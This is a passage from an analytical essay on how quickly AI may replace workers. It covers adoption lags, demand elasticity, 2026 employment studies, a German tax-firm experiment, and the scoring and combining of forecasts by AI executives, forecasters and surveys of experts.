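Many people also explain the outcome by saying that reading scans is only part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, reading took 36% of radiologists' time, and much of the rest went to supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the reading and needed no checking, hospitals could handle the same number of patients with 36% fewer radiologists. The profession would be far from extinct, but the cut would still be large, so radiologists' other duties can't explain why employment grew. The 36% may also be out of date. One of Mousa's readers pointed out that many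 radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans.

Rising demand and limited supply explain the high pay. Americans are older and more of them have health insurance, so they need more scans. But Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent* notes that Congress froze the number of Medicare-funded training places in 1997 and didn't meaningfully raise the cap until 2021. Of the first 200 places it added, six went to diagnostic radiology. When training places limit the number of radiologists, weaker demand would lower their pay before it reduced their number. The rise in pay is therefore better evidence than the headcount that AI hasn't reduced demand.

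AI is less likely to have created the demand by making scans cheaper, since only about 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice in 2024, and mostly as an assistant. Radiology is therefore good evidence that licensing, payment rules and unreliable performance can delay replacement by a decade. It is weak evidence about software development, where nobody needs a licence and the customer can run the program to see if it works.

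### Adding the lag to a date

Suppose AI can do a share $s$ of an occupation's hours, and employers who account for a share $a$ of those hours have fully adopted it. AI then does $s \times a$ of the work, and the adoption lag ends when

$$s \times a > 0.5.$$

If AI can do 90% of the hours in a job, employers accounting for 56% of those hours have to adopt it before it does half the work. If AI can do 70%, that share rises to 71%. Reading scans takes up 36% of radiologists' time, so AI that could do only that would never do most of their work, even if every hospital used it.

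The speed of past adoption has varied widely. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months, but Anthropic makes Claude and its employees are keen to use it. Mammography software took 12 years from approval to reach 74% of scans, even though Medicare paid doctors to use it for most of that time. Doctors still read every scan, including those on which the software was used.

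Most software companies are more like Anthropic than like a hospital, so a lag of one to three years after late 2027 seems reasonable for them. AI would then be doing most of their coding by some point between late 2028 and late 2030. Professions without licences might take three to six years after 2030, because their records are messier and their results are harder to check. A lag of ten years or more is plausible for work that the law reserves for licensed people. These lags are judgements based on a few cases, and adoption data for the specific occupation would be better where it exists.

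The range around the date has to widen too. If the capability date could be wrong by four years either way and the lag by three, and the two errors are independent, the total could be wrong by about $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$ years. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that arrives early by being unusually capable may also be easier to install and check. If they were perfectly correlated, the total could be wrong by seven years.

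Firms can also act before AI is good enough to replace workers. They may give it the easy tasks years earlier, which shortens the lag between AI being able to do a job and replacing the people who do it. Or they may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case jobs disappear before AI can do them.

### How demand changes the number of jobs

Suppose AI makes each worker $p$ times as productive. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the savings, the price falls to $1/p$ of what it was. How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If $e$ stays the same throughout, sales grow by a factor of $p^e$. Each sale needs only $1/p$ as much labour, so employment changes by the factor

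$$\frac{p^e}{p} = p^{\,e-1}.$$

Employment falls when $e$ is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The productivity gain affects only the size of the change.

The middle column applies the formula to the 3.6x gain worked out earlier for an AI that takes over 90% of a job's hours and needs some checking. The last column assumes that labour is half of the original cost and the other half, such as rent and equipment, doesn't get cheaper. The price then falls to 64% of its old level instead of 28%, so sales grow much less.

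| Price elasticity | Employment if labour is the only cost | Employment if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 190% | 54% |

The assumption about labour's share of costs matters as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment nearly doubles in one column and nearly halves in the other. If labour makes up half of costs, the elasticity would have to be about 2.9 to keep employment level. People who expect cheaper work to create more jobs often don't account for labour's share.

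Demand for the accounting clerk's work is probably inelastic, since a wholesaler doesn't need twice as many invoices entered just because entering them got cheaper. Seldo, by contrast, assumes that demand for software over the next ten years is practically unlimited. He points to the bad websites of dentists and schools, and to small businesses that run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. These are good reasons to think demand is elastic today, but it could become less so once these needs are met.

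Radiology has been through one such change already. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, productivity at Vancouver General rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Americans' use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Together, these figures imply that the number of radiologists needed per patient would have changed to between 81% and 126% of the old number. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. The comparison is crude because it applies one Canadian hospital's productivity to American patients. The switch to digital also reduced waiting times more than it reduced prices. The typical X-ray report for emergency patients who had gone home arrived after 38 hours instead of 76.

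*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated in a November 2026 report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019 (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were holding back on hiring rather than laying people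 off.

This estimate only compares employment with an old trend, so it doesn't measure how many of the missing jobs are due to AI. The gap would disappear if other causes had slowed white-collar job growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The timing also counts against AI as the whole explanation, since the decline began in spring 2023, and two years later the best models still succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour.

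Payroll records give better evidence, because they allow a comparison between occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Most of the change again came from less hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

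Several details suggest that AI is partly responsible. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new results, adds that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. We would expect this pattern if AI learns long-tail skills last.

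The economists still describe their results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but nobody can yet say whether it explains a quarter or most of it.

For programmers, the split between juniors and seniors looks even sharper. Seldo cites a 2026 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that entry-level hiring had fallen by 65% since 2019 at big technology companies and by 75% at early-stage startups. Engineers' share of hires nevertheless rose from 46% to 55%. Seldo takes this as a sign that demand for experienced engineers is healthy, but if total hiring fell by more than about 16%, these companies hired fewer engineers than before. The figures are also weak evidence about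 AI, because the comparison with 2019 includes the pandemic boom and the layoffs after it, and coding agents only became widely used in 2025.

Other researchers have found few effects. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when the new graduates were looking for work. It had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching. This is consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a shop manager can widen the gap in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment.

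In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from elsewhere. Danish researchers found almost no change in pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This is good evidence about chatbots, but the data predate the agents of 2026.

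In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper by the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude heavily. They found no detectable change in employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment but not in base pay. The two teams measured exposure and pay differently and studied different age groups, but their disagreement is still a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

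Employers have also overestimated how soon AI would let them cut staff. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from about a year ago in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14% said it had.

### What German tax advisers plan to do

Researchers can better learn how employers respond to AI's abilities by changing what employers believe about those abilities and seeing if their plans change. Brüll and colleagues did this with 1,736 German tax advisory firms. They first asked the firms what share of the core tasks in each of four occupations a computer could already do. They then showed randomly chosen firms the figures from a German government research institute, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers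 and 57% for auditors. Almost all the firms had guessed lower.

The firms that saw all four figures raised their own estimates by 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 for advisers. Yet their plans for hiring and dismissing staff over the next three years didn't detectably change, and neither did the number of jobs they advertised. They expected revenue growth to be 1.6 points higher and profit growth 2.6 points higher, but wage growth only 0.3 points higher. They also became more likely to plan training.

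The firms' reasons resemble those in radiology. Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so a firm that saves a clerk's time can use it to serve more clients. Many prices follow an official fee schedule, so they don't fall when the work gets cheaper to do. The demand formula therefore doesn't apply directly, and employment depends on how many clients are waiting at the current price. Advisers also said that clients want someone to talk to, and that some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox.

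Firms compete to hire tax clerks even though the institute rates 100% of their core tasks as automatable. That figure gives every core task equal weight, however long it takes, and measures only whether the technology exists. Ordinary accounting software could already do much of this work before generative AI, so the adoption lag for tax clerks may already be many years long.

The survey is a limited guide to the 2030s. The firms responded to a chart rather than to an AI system that had done their work, and they answered before the agents of 2026 existed. A three-year plan also can't show what the firms would do once they had no clients waiting.

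Among firms that already used AI regularly, the new information reduced both planned dismissals and planned hiring, much as in France. If employers cut staff mostly by not replacing people who leave, jobs will disappear slowly even where AI can do the work. An occupation that hires nobody and loses 5% of its workers a year takes about 13 years to halve, or between six and seven years if it loses 10% a year.

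## Judging the forecasts of investors, executives and experts

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was easy to check because he named a profession and a date. Many forecasts about AI and work omit the profession or the date, or include a word like "may" that makes them impossible to disprove. To judge a forecast, a reader needs the speaker's exact words, the deadline, and a fact that would show whether it was right.

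Amodei made three of the forecasts in the table below in one conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Kant, of the coding-model company Poolside, made his forecast in the World Economic Forum interview. Suleyman spoke to the Financial Times, and The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him at length. Elon Musk's remark about AGI comes from Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*. Musk's coding forecast comes from a Chinese paraphrase in Wallstreetcn's *明年年底，几乎所有数字工作AI都能干*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee spoke at a conference covered by Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*. Versions of the forecast linked to Vinod Khosla, another investor, differ on the deadline and on what the 80% is a share of.

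| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | What would settle it | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | AI's share of new code at named companies | False on most ways of counting |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "We may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Nothing, because of "may" | Too vague |
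| Amodei, March 2025 | AI that can do any remote work, in two to four years (70–80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Blind comparisons across whole remote jobs | Not due |
| Kant, about January 2025 | AI as capable as "all knowledge work" in 18 to 36 months | Mid-2026 to January 2028 | Blind comparisons with professionals in many fields | Not due, but the 18-month date has passed |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until an agent one would hire like an employee | October 2035 | Firms giving agents open-ended jobs | Not due |
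| Musk, January 2026 | AGI could arrive in 2026 | December 2026 | Nothing, because of "could" | Too vague |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most white-collar tasks "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 | Share of working hours that AI can cover alone | Not due |
| Musk, 2026 | AI codes at "Stockfish level" in 12 to 18 months | 2027 or early 2028 | The best programmers losing every contest to AI | Not due |
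| Khosla | AI does 80% of most jobs | Depends on the version | A study like the one for the accounting clerk | Too vague |
| Lee, December 2026 | AI will take more than 40% of jobs | None | Nothing, without a date | Too vague |

Of these ten forecasts, one has failed, five are not yet due and four are too vague to score, so the table is little help in judging how well any of these people forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field as a whole lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy.

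Kant forecast 18 months in his optimistic case and 36 in his pessimistic one. The 18 months ended in July 2026, when the best AI passed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so his optimistic forecast was clearly wrong. His standard was much stricter than the 90% test, and he called the outcome extremely probable but not certain.

Musk's standard is just as high. Stockfish is a chess program that even a world champion has no realistic chance of beating, so AI could pass the 90% test for programmers long before it was as good at programming as Stockfish is at chess.

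If Khosla's 80% means 80% of the hours in each job, it is a weaker claim than the 90% test. By the formula used for the clerk, it would let each worker produce at most five times as much, compared with ten times at 90%. But some people repeat it as a forecast that 80% of jobs will disappear, which is a different claim. Khosla also said that Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The condition is sensible, but it means almost any failure could be blamed on politics. Separate forecasts about the technology and the politics would be easier to score.

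### Amodei and 90% of the code

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the verdict depends on it.

| Code counted | AI's share | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Unknown | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
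| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Probably |

After six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the forecast had not come true for the industry as a whole, though it noted that the share of code written by AI would be hard to measure. Most listeners probably took Amodei to mean the industry, since he was talking about programming in general. His forecast looks more accurate if it is read as covering only Anthropic.

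Amodei's account of whether his forecast came true changed. Redwood Research reports that in September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%", mostly below the forecast. In October he told the businessman Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, the part journalists repeated, but added that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly".

Other Anthropic staff have also given figures that differ from the company's. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Four months later Anthropic's figure for merged code was just over 80%. Cherny had submitted 49 changes in two days, all written by Claude, and may have assumed that his colleagues worked the same way, or he may have been counting other code.

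Redwood Research also estimated how much the failure should count against Amodei. It read "three to six months" as a median of 4.5 months, with roughly a 65% chance of success within six. That leaves 35% for what happened. One way to compare forecasters is in bits, where one bit means that one of them gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did. Against a critic who had put the chance of failure at 80%, Amodei would lose by

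$$\log_2 \frac{0.80}{0.35} \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}.$$

Redwood estimated the penalty at a little over one bit. That is small, about what a forecaster would lose by giving heads a 50% chance when a rival had correctly predicted heads with certainty. One such miss shouldn't change anyone's opinion of Amodei very much. Redwood was more concerned that he hadn't clearly admitted the miss.

It is more useful to measure how late the forecast was. Redwood expected AI's share of merged code to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months. In month 14 Anthropic reported just over 80%, though it considered that figure conservative. If the share passed 90% in June 2026, the forecast took 15 months to come true, more than three times Amodei's implied median. Amodei was still much closer than anyone who expected AI's share to stay in the low single digits, where it had been before February 2025.

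People also disagree about whether lines of code were the right thing to count. In a forum thread titled *Dario Amodei*, one scorer marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense", reasoning that the number of lines is irrelevant to what AI can do. Another participant replied that lines are a natural measure of an amount of code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) allows that AI may well have been writing 90% of all new lines a year after the forecast. But it argues that much of this code belongs to apps and services that nobody would have written otherwise, so AI had not simply taken over 90% of programmers' typing. Amodei himself said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

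### Suleyman and 18 months

In a Financial Times interview published in February 2026, Suleyman said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

"Fully automated" could mean that AI can do the tasks alone or that employers have handed them over to it. "Most" presumably means more than half, but he didn't say whether he meant half of the tasks or half of the hours. A fair criterion would use hours, as for the accounting clerk. The forecast would then come true if, by the end of August 2027, AI could do the work that fills more than half of the hours in these four occupations, without corrections and as well as most people who do it.

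The evidence on AI's ability is mixed. At its average pace since October 2025, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would rise from 41.3% to just over 50% in February 2027 and 68% by August. But the index's projects come with complete briefs, and when Hong and colleagues gave AI messier office work, no model completed any task to the standard for employees. AI has perhaps a one-in-three chance of meeting the criterion on time.

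If Suleyman meant that employers would have handed over most of the work to AI, his forecast will almost certainly fail. Even software companies probably need a year or more to adopt a new AI ability, and law and accounting firms need longer.

Suleyman explained himself on a podcast from The Verge in June 2026, saying he expected small office duties to "increasingly become digitized, automated", according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*. In *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, Mousicos (2026) describes him as expecting AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles.

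He weakened the forecast in June, because helping someone with a task is much less than fully automating it. But this was only partly the reversal that several outlets reported, since he had spoken about tasks in February too. The headline of Angelo's article had changed his "most of those tasks" to "all white-collar work". Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, describes the new version as covering only "mundane tasks", which AI arguably automates already. A scorer should hold him to the February wording and record the June version as a separate forecast.

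In The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), Sarah O'Connor calls the prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful", because it shows how little people appreciate what other people's jobs involve. She wrote in September 2026, five months before the earliest deadline, which was too soon to call the forecast wrong. But her explanation is a good one, because if Epoch AI's staff could overlook part of their own work when discussing it on a podcast, an executive describing an accountant's job from outside will overlook more.

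### Forecasters who expected too little, or changed their minds

The best-known change of mind is Karpathy's. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried new coding agents two months later and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", and compared the agents to a powerful alien tool.

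Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, treats this as a complete reversal, but someone could hold both views. Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for an agent that one could hire like an employee, while his December remarks are about programming. He certainly underestimated how soon agents would be useful for programming, but his ten-year forecast can't be proved too long until AI does that wider job.

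Similarly, Wiblin was finishing a video on why experts had pushed back their AGI forecasts when opinion swung back toward earlier dates. He points out that Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores had been rising at a roughly constant rate since September 2024, so opinion changed much more abruptly than measured abilities did. This is a reason to give little weight to the mood of a particular month.

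On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

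By November METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. On that figure, her original forecast was almost exactly right and her correction was far too high. The comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its tasks by then, and companies' unreleased models may have longer horizons.

Cotra had good reasons for the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and agents had written a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications. But she probably should have revised less in response to a single, very uncertain estimate. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened, but this doesn't count against her, because events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

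The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts, so its record is unusually easy to follow. These are two of its authors' median forecasts for Automated Coder and their estimates of how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*, the scenario the project published in April 2025.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
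| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change to METR's improved measurements, new models that kept to the faster trend, and the forecasters' shorter estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time, so roughly a third of his 18-month shift came from an impression rather than a measurement.

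The pace estimates can also be used to project a date. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 35 months and end in March 2028. At 70–90%, it would end between mid-2027 and January 2028. Lifland and colleagues scored their own scenario, and someone else might have scored it less favorably. Even at 65%, though, the scenario's events took only about one and a half times as long as predicted, a much smaller error than Amodei's on code.

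The project's forecast timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened three times in 2026, most recently in November. If forecasters use all their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction may mean that the forecasters were too slow to believe the trend, or that 2026 brought a run of surprises.

### Surveys of experts

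Surveys avoid relying on whoever speaks most often, but small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116.

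The two questions sound alike, but the answers put the second event 69 years after the first. The second should come no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Respondents may have understood it that way, but the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps respondents thought of test problems when asked about "every task" and of surgeons and priests when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the reason, at least one of the medians can't reflect what respondents would believe after thinking it through.

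The answers were also unstable. In the survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so one date moved by 13 years and the other by 48. Asking about the same event in different ways shifted the estimates by another 10 to 15 years. For example, people tend to give later dates when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

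Even without these problems, the 2023 survey would be a weak guide to the 2030s, because the respondents answered before anyone had useful coding agents and were experts in building AI, not in what accountants or lawyers do. Researchers did much better on the 2016 translation question, which described one skill and had a median forecast only eight years away. Surveys are therefore most useful for narrow milestones that are expected soon.

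Repeated surveys also make it easier to judge experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly asks a panel of AI researchers, economists and other specialists about measurable developments in AI. As the date for each question passes, the institute can check which experts were right, whereas answers to a one-off survey about 2047 can't be checked for decades. The panel began only in 2025, so its record is still short.

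### What executives know and what they stand to gain

AI executives have a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon do most work, because this belief helps them raise money, recruit staff and sell subscriptions. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, mentions the common criticism that American executives talk about mass unemployment to make their models seem more powerful. Lee isn't American, but he founded the AI company 01.AI, so the criticism could apply to him too.

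The same interest can also push forecasts the other way, because a company that wants friendly customers and lenient regulators may prefer to predict that AI will help workers rather than replace them. In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Suleyman softened his forecast a few weeks later. Both may have been responding to the evidence, since employment had held up better than many people feared. But because bias can run in either direction, a reader can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of years to an executive's date.

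Selection may distort the forecasts that reach the public more than dishonesty does. Suppose 100 executives honestly give dates spread evenly from 2027 to 2046, and journalists quote only the ten earliest. Readers will see no date after 2028, although the group's median is around 2036. Selection also affects who becomes an executive. Kant and his co-founder started Poolside after ChatGPT convinced them that a huge change would come within about ten years. People who expected it to take fifty years were less likely to start such a company.

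Retelling adds further errors. In two cases, the version that most people read is more dramatic than the original. Mousicos writes that Amodei predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but according to The Decoder, he said it could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. An article by the Council on Foreign Relations describes Claude as running "its operating code" 52 times faster than eleven months earlier. Anthropic's figure was how much Claude sped up a piece of code in an exercise.

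Insiders have information that others lack. They use models months before release, see which training methods are working and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. METR's staff relied partly on evidence that the public couldn't see when they estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that insiders' opinions should therefore be given some weight. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must be evidence in favour that some of them think they can.

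It is fairly weak evidence, because some insiders would probably say so anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance of hearing such predictions if coding automation is coming by 2029, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Someone who started at even odds should then move to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 60\%.$$

Access to an unreleased model helps an executive predict what AI will do in six months, but is little help in predicting how a hospital or a tax office will respond. Altman said that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

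Insiders can also misjudge which skills AI will acquire first. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted its direction towards code. That gap is significant for a forecast that gives separate dates to coding and rarer skills.

Executives' statements about AI are most useful when they predict what it will be able to do in the next year or so, in fields where their own staff use it. Redwood Research suggests trusting precise claims in a company's official documents more than remarks in interviews, because more people check the documents before publication.

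### How to combine forecasts

1. **Rewrite each forecast as the same event.** Specify the work, the comparator, the share of the job and whether the forecast is about ability, use or employment. Leave out any forecast that can't be rewritten without guessing what the speaker meant.
2. **Convert dates into probabilities.** Ask how likely each forecaster thinks the event is by a fixed date. Averaging the dates themselves gives silly results, since the average of 2027, 2030 and 2116 is about 2058, a year that none of the three forecasters would defend.
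3. **Group forecasts that share evidence.** Three authors using one model, or five executives citing the same chart, should count as little more than one forecast.
4. **Correct for the record, cautiously.** Amodei's code forecast took at least three times as long as he implied, *AI 2027* about 1.1 to 1.5 times, and Cotra's January forecast needed almost no correction. Doubling the waiting time in executives' forecasts is a reasonable compromise until more of them come due.
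5. **Weight the groups and average.** Give more weight to groups with measurements or a good record, but keep at least one that disagrees with the rest.
6. **Write down the result and a date for reviewing it.** When the deadline comes, score the original wording.

The example below considers whether AI will be able to pass the 90% test in most computer-based professions by the end of 2030. The probabilities are rough conversions of forecasts about somewhat different events, and the weights are a matter of judgement.

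| Group | Probability by the end of 2030 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 70% | 30% |
| Projections from benchmarks of professional work | 60% | 30% |
| Executives, after doubling the wait | 60% | 10% |
| Sceptics such as Karpathy and Narayanan | 20% | 20% |
| The 2023 survey of AI researchers | 15% | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | **About 50%** | |

The executives' figure relies mainly on Amodei's hunch in February 2026 that AI would match an experienced video editor in about two years. Doubling that time gives a date of early 2030, slightly before the deadline.

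Giving all five groups equal weight lowers the average only to 45%. Leaving out the sceptics and the survey raises it to 64%, and leaving out the AI Futures Project lowers it to 42%. The choice of groups therefore affects the average more than small changes to their weights do. Someone who reads only executives or only sceptics will get an overconfident answer.
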